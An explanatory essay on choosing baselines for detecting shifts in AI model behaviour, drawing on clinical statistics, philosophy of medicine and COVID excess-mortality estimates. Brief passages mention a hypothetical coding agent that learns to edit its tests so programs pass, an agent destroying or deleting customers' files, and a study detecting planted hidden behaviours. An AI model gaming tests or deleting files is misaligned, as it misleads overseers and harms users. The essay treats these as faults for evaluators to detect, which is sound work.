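More recent work uses questions chosen to reveal particular behaviour. Kaplan cites a 2025 study by Zanbaghi and colleagues that detects planted hidden behaviours from changes in a model's answers to a fixed set of questions. According to Kaplan, the study doesn't report the smallest change it could have detected.

### Combining old records with fresh runs

An evaluator who has both old records and a fresh control can use the two together. A *power prior* includes the old data at a reduced weight *a*, between 0 and 1. For failure counts, this amounts to multiplying both the old failures and the old runs by *a* before adding the fresh ones:

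baseline rate = (*a* × old failures + fresh failures) / (*a* × old runs + fresh runs).

With a weight of 0.2, the 29 failures in 10,000 January runs count as 5.8 in 2,000. Adding the 8 failures in 2,000 fresh runs gives 13.8 in 4,000, a failure rate of 0.345%.

| Weight of old runs | Failures counted | Runs counted | Baseline rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fresh runs only) | 8 | 2,000 | 0.400% |
| 0.2 | 13.8 | 4,000 | 0.345% |
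| 0.5 | 22.5 | 7,000 | 0.321% |
| 1 (full pooling) | 37 | 12,000 | 0.308% |

The weight should depend on how much results drift. If the failure rate of an unchanged model typically shifts between periods by τ (a standard deviation, not counting sampling noise), a reasonable weight for *H* old runs is

*a* = 1 / [1 + *H*τ² / (*p*(1 − *p*))].

For 10,000 old runs and a failure rate of 0.3%, a weight of 0.2 corresponds to a typical shift (τ) of about 0.11 percentage points. With that much drift, even an unlimited number of old runs would count as only about 2,500 fresh ones. This fits the advice of Hatswell and colleagues to reduce the weight further when historical controls greatly outnumber current ones. Estimating τ takes several past re-runs of an unchanged model, so an evaluator who has none must choose the weight by judgement.

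In other methods, the data determine whether the old records are used. *Test-then-pool* checks whether the old and fresh controls differ significantly, pools them fully if they don't, and discards the old data if they do. In this example, 11 failures in the 2,000 fresh runs would not differ from the January rate at the 5% significance level, so the evaluator would pool the runs and get a baseline of 0.33%. With 12 failures, the evaluator would discard the January runs, and the baseline would jump to 0.60%.

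*Evaluation of the Fill-it-up-design to use historical control data* describes a stricter approach that uses the old data only if a test shows that the two controls are equivalent. If the evaluator allowed a difference of up to 0.1 points, 2,000 fresh runs could never show equivalence, because their margin of error is about 0.2 points. The paper also recommends deciding which data are eligible before searching the historical records. An evaluator should likewise choose the weight before seeing the new version's results, since that choice can change the verdict.

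According to Hatswell and colleagues, most of these methods give old data less weight the more they differ from the fresh data, but none guarantees that the false alarm rate stays at the intended 5%. *A novel equivalence probability weighted power prior for using historical control data* warns that inconsistent historical data can bias the result, increase false alarms and make real effects harder to detect.

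Suppose the old version fails 20 of its 2,000 fresh runs, or 1.0%, instead of 8. That is 4.5 standard errors above the January rate, so the difference is unlikely to be chance. At a weight of 0.2, the combined baseline would be 0.645%, which matches the failure rate in neither period. A new version that also fails 1.0% of the time would look much worse than this baseline, although it is no worse than the old version under the same conditions.

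The evaluator should then look for the cause before combining the old records with the fresh runs. If today's grader also finds more failures in the stored January outputs, the grader has changed. If it doesn't, the tools, the servers or the supposedly pinned model may have changed. After confirming that the fresh runs were sound, the evaluator should use only those runs as the baseline.

Re-running the old model can also give a misleading result. Peto, Pike and colleagues (1976), in *Design and analysis of randomized clinical trials requiring prolonged observation*, recommend comparing a trial's control group with earlier patients for this reason. If the controls did much worse than past experience suggests, an apparent benefit of the new treatment is probably due to chance. Similarly, if the old model does unusually badly when re-run, a new model can look like an improvement when it isn't.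 Re-running the old model again on another day would show whether the bad result was a one-off.

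## What does philosophy of medicine say about which past counts as normal?

Re-running an old model can show that a new version behaves differently, but not that the old version was normal. Philosophers of medicine face a similar problem in defining health. They disagree about whether a healthy organ is simply one that works as well as most others and, if so, whose organs to count and over how many years. They write about organisms, so the comparisons with AI models that follow extend their arguments beyond what they proposed.

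### Boorse's theory

In *Health as a Theoretical Concept*, Boorse (1977) set out to define disease without relying on opinions about what is good for people. He argued that whether a condition is undesirable doesn't determine whether it is a disease. Being short can lower a person's quality of life more than a minor allergy does, but only the allergy is a disease, and cowpox is a disease even for someone it protects from smallpox. Rarity doesn't determine it either, since red hair is unusual but healthy, and tooth decay is a disease even though nearly everyone gets it.

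His definition, known as the *biostatistical theory*, has four clauses:

1. The *reference class* is a natural class of organisms that share one functional design, such as people of the same sex and a similar age.
2. A *normal function* of a body part is the contribution that such parts typically make, within that class, to the individual's survival and reproduction.
3. *Health* means that every part is ready, when the occasion arises, to perform its normal functions at least as efficiently as is typical.
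4. A *disease* is an internal state that reduces one or more of these abilities below typical efficiency.

The first clause explains why a baby who can't walk is healthy and an adult who can't walk is not. The second separates a part's functions from the other things it does. A heart pumps blood and makes a noise, but only the pumping typically helps people survive. One lucky case does not make an effect a function, so if a squirrel avoided being run over because its tail was caught in a crack, defence against cars would not become a function of squirrels' tails.

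The third clause covers faults that have not yet done harm. People with haemophilia have a disease even if they never bleed, because their blood would not clot properly if they did. By this standard, the bug that deleted Claude's earlier reasoning after an idle hour was a fault in every session, including those that were never idle that long.

The fourth clause applies to each part separately, so two people can perform equally well even if only one is healthy. Boorse's example is two men who can't lift a heavy weight. One has ordinary muscles, and the other is a strong man with Addison's disease, in which the adrenal glands produce too little of certain hormones. A test of the glands would reveal a difference that a lifting test would miss. Similarly, Kaplan's measurements of a model's internal activity revealed a change that its answers hardly showed.

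All four clauses depend on what is typical, which has to be measured over some period. Boorse did not need to specify one because he thought that species change very slowly. He wrote that biological designs have a "massive constancy" except over evolutionary time. A doctor who treats an inflamed pancreas can assume that it is near the stomach and makes the same enzymes as everyone else's, and it hardly matters whether the textbook's data are ten or fifty years old.

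### When everyone is ill

If a disease spreads to the whole population, it becomes typical and no longer counts as a disease under the fourth clause. Boorse saw this problem himself, and his examples included tooth decay, lungs irritated by polluted air and the thickening of arteries with age.

He could explain why tooth decay is a disease even if everyone has some: no particular spot on a tooth is typically decayed, so each cavity is abnormal for its location. That doesn't work for lung irritation, which affects the whole lung in everybody. He therefore proposed that any limitation caused by the environment should also count as a disease. This covers the irritated lungs, but he accepted that his theory still did not allow for a universal genetic disease. It also couldn't classify the internal decline of old age as a disease, although some medical books do. He called these cases anomalies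 that needed more work.

Neander (1991) raised a more basic objection in *Functions as Selected Effects*. On a theory like Boorse's, if enough people fall ill "we cease to be diseased, which is nonsense". For example, if every human heart stopped pumping properly, pumping would no longer be what hearts typically do. By Boorse's second clause, it would then no longer be their function, so no heart would be failing at it.

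Garson's *There Are No Ahistorical Theories of Function* reports Boorse's 2002 reply that what is typical of a species must include some of its history. Boorse said the period should be longer than "a lifetime or two" and might cover "millennia". Over that period, a disease that spread to everyone last year would still be atypical compared with thousands of years of healthy people.

This makes Boorse's standard a very long moving baseline, which postpones the problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose the population stays the same size, and a condition becomes typical once it has affected everyone for more than half of the period. A permanent universal disease would then become normal after 40 years if the period covers the last 80, and after 1,000 years if it covers the last 2,000. Ending the baseline before the outbreak, as the study of health care in Japan did, would solve this, but it requires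 knowing that there was an outbreak and when it began, which the baseline was supposed to help find out.

Garson is mainly interested in how the reply affects Boorse's theory, which Boorse had defended partly because it did not depend on the past. If lions came into existence by accident this morning, many people would still say that their hearts were for pumping blood. But if what is typical depends on centuries of lion history, these lions have no typical functions. Garson argues that other supposedly ahistorical theories also depend on the past. One defines a trait's function by how the trait would help an animal in its "natural habitat", and its proponents accept that when the environment suddenly changes, the natural habitat is still the old one for a while. If the Arctic ice melts, a polar bear's thick fur does not immediately become a defect. Garson suspects that "natural habitat"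 just means the place where the species has recently done well.

Conley (2025) replies in *Functions and History* that Garson has misinterpreted these theories, and that the mistake is instructive because it exposes assumptions about what a definition of function is supposed to do in science. If Conley is right, Boorse may be entitled to call his theory ahistorical after all, but Neander's problem would remain. To recognise a fault that everyone now has, a doctor needs something to compare people with other than their current condition, whether or not the definition of function mentions history.

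In *Statistical theories of functions and the problem of epidemic disease* (2013), Kraemer revised the statistical approach to handle diseases that affect most or all of a population. He defined the normal range of a trait as within two standard deviations of the average in its reference class. He also held that a trait keeps a function that some generations never have occasion to use, as long as instances of the trait would typically have performed it had the occasion arisen. Biologists often can't check such a claim, but an AI evaluator often can. For example, if no customer has asked an agent to restore a damaged database this year, the evaluator can set it that task in a test.

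### What a trait was selected for

Neander's own theory defines a trait's function as the effect for which natural selection favoured it. In a later article, Garson explains this *selected-effects theory* with the stripes of zebras. Biting flies avoid landing on striped surfaces, so striped zebras left more offspring than others, and the function of the stripes is to deter flies. Because past selection determines a trait's function, a heart whose present condition prevents it from performing its function is malfunctioning, even if every other heart in the world has failed too.

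But this theory needs a limit on how long ago the selection can have happened, because traits can lose their old functions. If selection in the distant past were enough, the human appendix might still count as an organ for digesting tough plants. "Modern history" versions of the theory therefore require recent selection. Schwartz, in *Proper Function and Recent Selection*, objects that some traits with obvious functions may not have undergone recent selection. If every member of a species has had the same working trait for a very long time, natural selection has had no differences to act on.

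*The Continuing Usefulness Account of Proper Function* (2002) proposes a compromise in which a trait has a function only if selection favoured it for that effect at some time, perhaps long ago, and it has also been useful recently. This solves the problem of the missing variation but leaves "recently" undefined. If a disease stopped an organ from working in everyone for long enough, the organ would apparently still lose its function.

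Garson extends the theory to selection that doesn't involve reproduction. For example, an infant may learn by trial and error that a piercing cry brings its father faster than a quiet one. Garson thinks this learning is enough to give the piercing cry a function. Critics reply that hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones, and that nobody thinks a rock's hardness has a function. Garson has tried to word the theory so it excludes such cases.

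Training an AI model resembles trial-and-error learning, because the developer rewards some outputs and adjusts the model to make similar ones more likely. The selected-effects theory might therefore supply a standard for a new model that has no record of use, but that standard could count unwanted behaviour as normal. Suppose a developer rewards a coding agent whenever its program passes the tests, and the agent learns to edit the tests. Training selected this behaviour because it made the program pass, so an evaluator applying the theory would have to call the cheating a normal function. What training rewarded can therefore help explain a behaviour, but it can't show that the behaviour is acceptable.

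### Who belongs in the comparison

Boorse's theory also depends on comparing people with the right group. Kingma (2007), in *What is it to be healthy?*, asks what makes a group the right one. If heavy drinkers had their own reference class, a damaged liver would be typical of it, and most heavy drinkers would count as healthy. Boorse can't exclude that class by saying its members are ill, because his theory is supposed to determine who is ill. He needs some other fact that justifies a class for women or for 50-year-olds but not one for heavy drinkers.

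Kingma looks in Boorse's phrase about a natural class with a uniform design for a fact that makes a reference class legitimate. Frequency can't make a class natural, because queen bees are rare and short-sighted people are common. Uniformity doesn't work either, since people with the same genetic syndrome also resemble one another in many ways. "Design" might refer to what natural selection maintains, but selection also maintains sickle-cell anaemia. Kingma concludes that the facts determine that she is a woman and that she is short-sighted, but not which of the two makes a legitimate reference class.

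She then imagines a rival theory that is identical to Boorse's except that it also divides people by sexual orientation. On Boorse's theory, homosexuality is a disease because it interferes with typical reproductive function. Boorse accepted this conclusion, though he denied that it made homosexuality bad or in need of treatment. On the rival theory, homosexuality is healthy. No measurement can show which theory is correct, so Kingma argues that Boorse's theory presupposes its answer. She accepts a more modest claim, that his method needs no value judgements *once somebody has chosen the reference classes*.

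An AI evaluator can hide a fault in the same way. If the evaluator gives runs on overloaded servers their own baseline, poor answers from those servers will count as normal.

Wiśniewski (2012), in *A note on being healthy*, proposes a factual test for reference classes: the feature that defines a class must not reduce its members' chances of survival or reproduction compared with the species as a whole. Heavy drinking and diabetes fail this test, so neither can define a class. Kingma (2012), in *A note on being healthy*, answers that being male also fails, because men die younger than women in nearly all societies. If the test excluded only features that cause a larger reduction, it would allow a class for people with colds, because colds hardly affect survival. The test also excludes newborns, who have a higher death rate than average, although nobody wants to call being newborn a disease.

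Wiśniewski argued that age passes the test because the mere passage of time does not cause weakness. Kingma replies that if only causes count, someone can bring back a forbidden class under another description. Sugar in the urine does not cause the harm in diabetes, so "people with sugar in their urine" would be an acceptable class, although it consists largely of people with diabetes.

Kingma's reply seems decisive against this version of the test, and both of her objections apply to model runs. An evaluator can't reject a class just because its failure rate is high, since hard tasks form a legitimate class. A class with a harmless-sounding label can also select for the fault itself. For the agent that took more steps after an update made it clumsier, "runs of more than fifty steps" selects for clumsiness much as "people with sugar in their urine" selects for diabetes.

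Boorse's own reply, from 2014, is an analogy that Werkhoven (2020) describes and criticises in *Health and Reference Classes*. Suppose one theory defines a mare as an adult female horse and another defines it as an adult female mammal. The theories disagree about whether a sow is a mare, but knowing how people use the word is enough to settle the matter without a value judgement. Boorse thinks that medical usage settles the choice of reference classes in the same way. Werkhoven objects that every English speaker knows what a mare is, whereas nobody can tell whether a disputed condition is a disease just by understanding the word "disease". Critics could also say that medical usage reflects doctors' values. The analogy shows that people can choose between two definitions without a value judgement, but not that doctors chose their definitions that way.

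Werkhoven defends Boorse with better arguments, and first rejects the charge of circularity. He argues that a theory of health may use known cases of illness to justify its reference classes, just as a theory of causation may use known cases of cause and effect, provided that its definition can be understood without them. This is a convincing reply to the circularity charge, but it also means that the theory is most reliable for conditions that nobody disputes, where people need it least.

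He then argues that values do not determine which conditions count as diseases. Sterility is a disease even though parents with a large family and no contraception might welcome it, and ugliness is not a disease even though most people dislike it. These examples show that a disease is not simply whatever a person or a culture dislikes. They don't rule out a smaller role for values in disputed cases, such as the one in Kingma's argument.

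Werkhoven's last argument gives a practical rule that a condition can't define the reference class when people want to know whether it is a disease, because they have to compare those who have it with those who don't. Comparing short-sighted people only with one another wouldn't show whether short-sightedness is a disease. He thinks sex and species can still define classes, because it makes no sense to ask whether being female or being a parrot is healthy. He admits that age is less clear, and some philosophers argue that ageing is a disease.

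The rule works well once someone has asked a question, but it doesn't determine which questions are worth asking, which depends partly on people's interests. An evaluator with no reason to suspect a new reasoning setting may routinely compare only runs that share that setting, and so hide its effect. Kingma's modest claim therefore seems right for model evaluation. Once the evaluator has chosen the reference class, the failure rate is a matter of fact, but the choice depends on what the evaluator wants to find out and for whom.

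### How far below average is too far?

Even people who agree on a reference class have to decide where the normal range ends. Boorse called this cutoff conventional but thought its exact position rarely mattered, because most diseases reduce some function to a level that is unusual by any reasonable standard.

Schwartz (2007), in *Defining Dysfunction*, thinks it matters more often than that. He describes Mr Smith, a 70-year-old patient whose *ejection fraction*, a measure of how much blood the heart pushes out at each beat, was about 50% after a heart attack. The average is about 60%, but 50% is still in the normal range. His ejection fraction later dropped to 20%, and he became short of breath because fluid was leaking into his lungs.

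A purely statistical rule might count the lowest 2% of the reference class as abnormal. Schwartz argues that when a disease affects far more than 2% of the class, this rule would count most cases as normal. Serious urinary trouble from an enlarged prostate affects more than 17% of men over 70, senility of the Alzheimer's type affects 16% of people over 85, and in some breeds of dog more than 30% have a serious hip disorder. Schwartz also argues that the rule would count some members of a very healthy group as ill. If every 20-year-old man had an ejection fraction between 50% and 70%, the lowest 2% would count as ill although nothing was wrong with them.

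Schwartz therefore combines frequency with consequences. He imagines two areas of the brain that both lose cells with age. In the first, the worst-performing 30% of 70-year-old men have symptoms of Parkinson's disease. In the second, only the worst-performing 2% do. He thinks doctors would draw the line between normal and abnormal at 30% for the first area and 2% for the second, and that they would be right.

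For Schwartz, a bad consequence counts only if it significantly reduces an ability that has been standard in the species for a long time. He excludes personal wishes, because otherwise a vain man who wanted a higher ejection fraction would have heart disease. He doesn't require an effect on survival, since a blind person in a supportive society may live as long as anyone else. The past therefore helps determine which consequences matter, as well as what is typical.

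Hausman (2014) notes that this challenges Boorse, because the boundary of disease now seems to depend on evaluating effects. He thinks statistics play only a limited part in Boorse's theory, which he sees as mainly comparing how efficiently parts of the body work. Boorse had anticipated part of the difficulty in a footnote. He suggested that if doctors do set different limits for different functions because of their values, one could keep a value-free concept of disease and say that doctors sometimes treat normal conditions.

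Both of Schwartz's problems affect control limits for AI models. Suppose an agent makes 10 million runs a week and normally fails 20,000 times. The standard deviation is about 141, so the upper limit is about 20,424. A week with 20,500 failures would produce a signal, even though the failure rate rose only from 0.200% to 0.205%. The opposite problem is that serious harm can produce no signal, as with the first section's example of an agent that steadily destroys customers' files.

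### Letting costs decide when to act

An evaluator can follow Boorse's suggestion by keeping the measurement separate from the decision. The evaluator uses the baseline to measure how unusual a week is, then decides when to act by weighing how harmful each possible mistake would be.

Let *p* be the probability that the model has really deteriorated. If the evaluator does nothing, the expected loss is *p* times the cost of a miss. If the evaluator acts, it is (1 − *p*) times the cost of a false alarm. Acting is better when

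*p* × cost of a miss > (1 − *p*) × cost of a false alarm.

If a miss costs *R* times as much as a false alarm, this becomes

*p* > 1/(1 + *R*).

When missing a real deterioration is 50 times as bad as raising a false alarm, the evaluator should act whenever the probability of deterioration exceeds 1/51, or about 2%. Most of the resulting alarms may be false, but acting on them is still worthwhile overall.

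The evaluator still has to work out *p*. Suppose the agent normally fails 20 times a week, and the only possible deterioration raises this to 30. Before seeing the week's data, the evaluator thinks there is a 1% chance that this has happened, so the odds are 1 to 99. After a week with *x* failures, the odds are

odds = (1/99) × 1.5^*x* × e^(−10).

Each failure multiplies the odds by 1.5, because 30 is 1.5 times 20. The last factor accounts for the ten extra failures a week expected from the deteriorated agent. The table shows how the costs then determine how many failures should trigger action.

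| Cost of a miss, compared with a false alarm | Act if *p* exceeds | Failures needed in one week | False alarms if nothing has changed | Chance of detecting a rise to 30 in one week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 1/2 | 36 | One in about 1,250 weeks | 16% |
| 10 times as much | 1/11 | 31 | One in about 74 weeks | 45% |
| 50 times as much | 1/51 | 27 | One in about 13 weeks | 73% |

The usual limit of three standard deviations would require 34 failures to raise an alarm. For this agent, that limit would suit someone who thinks a miss is only a few times as bad as a false alarm. If the failures destroy customers' files and a false alarm takes an engineer one afternoon, a limit of 27 is more sensible, even though it means about four false alarms a year.

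An unchanged agent has about an 8% chance of failing 27 or more times in a week, so many researchers would not call 27 failures significant. But the probability that the agent has deteriorated is 2.5%, which is above the threshold of 1/51. The threshold applies to this probability, not to the 8% from the significance test.

The 1% in this calculation is a guess unless the evaluator has a record of past faults, and real deteriorations vary in size. The formula also assumes that acting in time prevents the whole loss. Finally, the result depends on the action being considered. Asking an engineer to read some logs is much less disruptive than switching the agent off, so the same week could justify the first but not the second.

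### A standard from outside the record

Doctors can rely on a pancreas being much the same from one century to the next, but an AI model can change within months, as ChatGPT-5 did. A baseline long enough to satisfy Boorse would therefore mix results from many different models. A new release, like the lions that came into existence this morning, works but has no history from which to say what is typical.

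Universal disease is also a much more practical problem for models than for people. Schwartz knew of no disease that affects everyone, but all copies of a model have the same weights, so a flaw in the weights is present in every copy from the start. Such a flaw is like the universal genetic disease that Boorse's theory could not accommodate. Faults in the surrounding software, such as the misrouted requests of August 2025, are more like environmental injuries, and they are easier to recognise because the model has earlier runs without them.

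A written specification can reveal on the first day a flaw that has been there since release, which no choice of baseline dates can do. Schwartz explains why with the example of his own laser printer, a cheap one for home offices. It is slower and less durable than most, but it is in perfect working order because it does what its makers planned. Printers of the same model might print anywhere from eight to twelve pages a minute. Which of those speeds are normal depends on the manufacturer's specifications, the promises in its advertising and what buyers generally understand. Natural selection provides no such standards for a heart, so Schwartz thinks appeals to biological "design" can't determine where dysfunction begins.

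AI models, like printers, have makers with intentions. Some developers publish documents that describe how their models should behave, and a company that uses a model can write its own rules for the job. If the rules forbid an agent from deleting files without permission, every such deletion is a fault, no matter how long the agent has been doing it or how many other agents do it.

However, the three sources Schwartz gives for a printer's standard can conflict. When Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, the product did what its maker intended but not what many customers wanted. An evaluator who judged the product only by the developer's intentions would have found no fault. A developer also has a reason to write specifications that its models already meet.

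Specifications need tolerances as well. A rule that an agent must never delete files without permission doesn't determine whether one violation in a million runs should stop a release, so the evaluator has to weigh the consequences again. No specification can list every fault. A developer might never think to forbid the stray Thai and Chinese characters that appeared in Claude's answers in August 2025, but a comparison with earlier answers would show that they were new.

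## How can an evaluator defend the choice of window?

An evaluator who picks the baseline window after seeing the results can often find one that supports the verdict they prefer. In the first section's example, December looked clearly anomalous against one baseline and normal against another. A reader who saw only one of these verdicts couldn't tell whether the evaluator had tried the other baseline.

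Trying several windows also produces more false alarms. If each comparison has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in *k* comparisons is

1 − 0.95^*k*.

When an evaluator tries five baseline windows, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 23% if the comparisons were independent. They are not fully independent, because the evaluator compares every baseline with the same recent runs. For five baselines that don't overlap, each as long as the recent window, the chance is about 18%. It is lower still when baselines overlap, because they also share some of their own runs.

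Freedom to choose the window can also hide a real problem. Suppose a model has deteriorated, and each of five independent comparisons has an 80% chance of detecting the deterioration. A developer who publishes only the most reassuring comparison will report the problem only if all five detect it, which has a probability of 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

An evaluator can choose a misleading baseline without being dishonest. An engineer looking at a graph of weekly failures will naturally start the baseline where the line is flat and end it just before the rise. If the flat stretch was partly luck, the rise will look bigger than it is.

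One remedy is to make the choice with one set of data and test it on another. After a preliminary run showed the clearest shifts in two dimensions of alignment, Kaplan wrote new questions for both and reported only the results from the new questions. Similarly, an evaluator can choose a window by looking at old data and then apply it only to the weeks that follow the choice.

### A baseline that failed in public

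During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers estimated *excess mortality*, the number of deaths above what they would have expected without the pandemic. The expected number had to come from earlier years, so the estimate depended on the baseline.

In May 2022 the World Health Organization (WHO) estimated that Germany had 195,000 excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. Ferenci (2023) notes in *Comparing methods to predict baseline mortality for excess mortality calculations* that this was higher than every previous estimate, including one of 85,123. The WHO team later lowered its figure to 122,000 and explained the error in *The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic*.

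The team had raised Germany's death counts for 2016 to 2018 to allow for unrecorded deaths, although Germany records deaths very reliably. This made deaths appear to dip in 2019. The team then fitted a *spline*, a flexible curve, which followed the dip and predicted too few deaths for 2020 and 2021. The revised estimate used the original counts and a straight line.

It is unclear how much of the error came from the curve. According to the WHO team, the curve and the straight line give similar results with the original counts. But when Ferenci fitted a curve to the original counts for 2015 to 2019, it still turned downwards. The WHO team hadn't published how flexible its curve was, so Ferenci had to assume a setting, which may explain the disagreement.

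The first estimate had a 95% interval of 161,000 to 229,000, and the revised one has an interval of 101,000 to 143,000. The intervals don't overlap because the first allowed for uncertainty within the chosen model but not for a bad choice of model. The standard error of a failure rate has the same limitation.

The WHO team also made its correction after seeing the result. Its reasons are still convincing, because anyone could check the quality of Germany's records and the shape of the curve without knowing how many people died in the pandemic. The team made the same correction for Sweden, where it raised the estimate from 11,300 to 13,400. However, a similar error would have been easier to miss in a country whose estimate looked plausible.

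### Writing the choice down first

The simplest defence is to write down the window, gap, reset rule and threshold before the recent data exist, and to give a dated copy to someone outside the team. If only the comparison in this plan counts, the evaluator can't search for a more favourable one. The plan has to cover the smaller choices too. If it doesn't specify whether to count unfinished runs, reweight the task mix or exclude a week with a server fault, those three yes-or-no choices allow eight different analyses.

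A plan can still be bad even if it wasn't designed to produce a particular result. The WHO team's standard method, for example, was unsuitable for Germany. Evaluators therefore need a way to correct a plan openly, by recording the reason for the change and publishing the old verdict beside the new one.

European law already requires this kind of plan for medical devices. Article 88 of *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017) requires manufacturers to report any statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of non-serious incidents or expected side effects that could significantly affect the balance between a device's benefits and risks. Manufacturers measure the increase against the frequency or severity they could foresee for a specific period, which they must state in the device's documentation. Their surveillance plan must also set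 out the statistical method and the observation period. The authorities can make their own assessment and order the manufacturer to act.

The European Commission's *Manufacturer Trend Report Document* describes a parallel rule for diagnostic tests, which covers expected erroneous results, and these are close to what an AI evaluator counts. But under Article 88, the manufacturer chooses the length of the period and the level of significance. A manufacturer that predicts a high rate of incidents will have fewer increases to report, so the rule depends on authorities checking the prediction.

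The EU's AI Act is less specific. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to have a monitoring plan and to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime. It doesn't require them to define a significant increase or an observation period. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for systems used in sensitive areas such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Many coding assistants and office agents will not count as high-risk, so such a plan will be voluntary for their developers. An AI system that is itself a medical device already falls under Article 88 of the Medical Device Regulation.

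### Testing the rule on quiet dates

Before using a rule, an evaluator can apply it to past weeks in which nothing changed and count the false alarms. If the rule should raise a false alarm in 5% of such weeks, 100 of them should produce about five, give or take two. Twelve false alarms would suggest that the failures vary more than the formula assumes, perhaps because they come in groups.

A strict limit is harder to check this way. With a rule that should give one false alarm in 370 weeks, the evaluator will probably see none in 100 weeks. But a rule that gives one every 100 weeks on average also has a 37% chance of giving none in that time. The evaluator can learn more from the distance between each week's count and the baseline, measured in standard deviations. Over many quiet weeks, these distances should have a standard deviation close to 1. If it is 1.5, a limit set at three standard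 deviations is really at two, and will give a false alarm about once in 22 weeks.

The evaluator should identify quiet weeks from the record of software releases and known faults, without looking at the failure counts. Otherwise, they may decide that any week with a signal wasn't quiet, and the rule will appear to give no false alarms. The record can miss unannounced changes, so running a pinned copy of the model repeatedly is a safer way to get data from an unchanged model.

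A test of this kind would probably have exposed the German error. Ferenci plotted the forecasts that different methods and settings would have produced from Germany's past deaths. Several were obviously implausible, including the one with the settings the WHO team had probably used. However, Ferenci already knew which country to look at.

*Estimating Global and Country-Specific Excess Mortality During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2022) reports that the WHO team tested its model by leaving out one country or one month at a time and predicting the missing deaths. The model's 95% intervals contained 91.6% of the results for the omitted countries and 92.9% for the omitted months. These results are good, but they are averages over many countries, so one country's baseline could still be badly wrong. An AI evaluator should therefore count false alarms separately for each major kind of task or group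 of customers.

### Planting changes of known size

The evaluator can use quiet dates to measure how often a rule gives false alarms. A rule that never signals would pass that test, so the evaluator also needs to measure how quickly the rule detects a real change. Kaplan created such changes by training models on known shares of harmful answers. An easier method is to add failures to old records, as the clinic study in the section on moving baselines did with a simulated epidemic.

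Suppose an agent normally fails 20 of its 10,000 weekly runs. To simulate a rise to 30, the evaluator picks a past week and, from then on, relabels about ten successful runs a week as failures. They repeat this from many starting dates and record how long the rule takes to signal each time. If the baseline window moves, it must include the relabelled runs just as it would include real failures. Some trials will reach the end of the records without a signal, and the evaluator has to report these too, because leaving them out would make the average delay look too short.

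Relabelling tests the statistics but not the grader. Anthropic's evaluations missed faults in 2025 partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes, and relabelled runs would not have revealed this. To test the whole system, engineers can break a tool in a private copy of the product and check whether the grader detects the fault. They should also plant faults that affect only a few customers, since ten failures spread evenly over a week may be harder to trace than ten from one account.

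An evaluator can also simulate the entire record. Ferenci simulated deaths from 2000 to 2023 under four long-term patterns, gave each method the years up to 2019, and compared its forecasts with the simulated deaths for 2020 to 2023. Baselines that started early gave steady forecasts that tended to be wrong in the same direction. Later starts reduced this bias but made the forecasts more erratic. The table shows the average squared error of three methods, each with its best settings for the pattern.

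| Long-term pattern of deaths | Average of past years | Straight line | WHO's type of curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 969 | 1,150 | 1,418 |
| Straight trend | 961 | 70 | 89 |
| Gently curved, like Germany's | 930 | 366 | 553 |
| Rising, then falling | 8,014 | 10,703 | 8,067 |

No method is best for every pattern. Ferenci describes the average as the worst method in almost all cases, but in this table it is the best of the three for two of the four patterns. An evaluator who tests rules only on planted sudden jumps may choose one that works badly for slow rises. Real records are more realistic, but they contain only the changes that happened to occur.

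### Reporting every reasonable window

An evaluator can also publish the verdict under each window a reader might reasonably have chosen. *Sensitivity Analysis of Excess Mortality due to the COVID‐19 Pandemic* (Nepomuceno, Klimkin and colleagues, 2022) does this for deaths in 26 countries in 2020. It uses baselines of 2010–19, 2015–19 and 2017–19, four forecasting methods, weekly and monthly data, and death rates with and without an adjustment for age.

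Changing the baseline years moved a country's estimate by between 0.1 and 55 deaths per 100,000. The choice between a plain average and a method that allowed for a trend mattered more, moving estimates based on age-adjusted rates by between 26 deaths per 100,000 in New Zealand and 130 in Lithuania. Switching from weekly to monthly data changed the estimates by less than four deaths per 100,000.

Lithuania's excess mortality was almost four times as high with a trend baseline as with a plain average, and the country rose from eleventh place to first. The lag formula from the section on moving baselines explains why. The years 2015 to 2019 are on average three years before 2020, so a difference of 130 per 100,000 between the two estimates implies that the death rate had been falling by about 43 per 100,000 a year. The plain average did not account for this decline, so it underestimated the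 excess.

The effect of changing the baseline years can also depend on the method. In *Assessing COVID-19-Related Excess Mortality Using Multiple Approaches*, one of three models gave similar estimates of excess deaths for Italy with baselines of 2011–19 and 2015–19. The other two gave much higher estimates with the longer baseline. An evaluator who tries several windows with only one method may therefore conclude too quickly that the choice of window doesn't matter.

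Sometimes the alternatives agree closely enough to support the same conclusion. For England and Wales, the four models in *Estimating the burden of the COVID-19 pandemic on mortality* gave between 49,056 and 57,419 excess deaths for the first 47 weeks of 2020. The highest estimate is 17% above the lowest, but all four indicate that the year was abnormal.

Agreement among windows is weaker evidence if they all share a fault. If a model began to deteriorate in March, July could look normal against baselines from April, May and June. The evaluator also has to decide which windows are reasonable, and a developer could fill the list with ones that are unlikely to reveal an anomaly. A good test is whether the evaluator can explain what each window is meant to find out without mentioning its result.

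Reporting five windows raises the chance of a false alarm again if any of them can trigger action. The evaluator can choose one window in advance as the main comparison and use the others only to interpret its result, or test each window at the 1% level instead of 5%. Testing at 1% keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at or below 5%, however much the windows overlap.

### Which choices matter most

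Nobody can report every combination of choices, so evaluators need to know which choices affect the result most. Researchers studied this question for COVID-19 vaccine safety. Some vaccinated people will have a stroke or a blood clot by coincidence, so regulators compare the rate of cases after vaccination with a *background rate*, the rate they would expect without the vaccine.

Li, Ostropolets and colleagues (2021), in *Characterising the background incidence rates of adverse events of special interest*, calculated background rates for 15 conditions in 13 databases covering more than 126 million people. Among women aged 65 to 74, the rate of deep vein thrombosis, a type of blood clot, ranged from 387 per 100,000 person-years in a British database to 1,443 in an American one. If doctors vaccinated 100,000 such women and found 60 clots in the next 28 days, the expected number would be about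 30 at the British rate and 111 at the American rate, so the vaccine would look either seriously dangerous or strongly protective depending on the database used. Li and colleagues recommend taking the background rate from the same database as the new cases.

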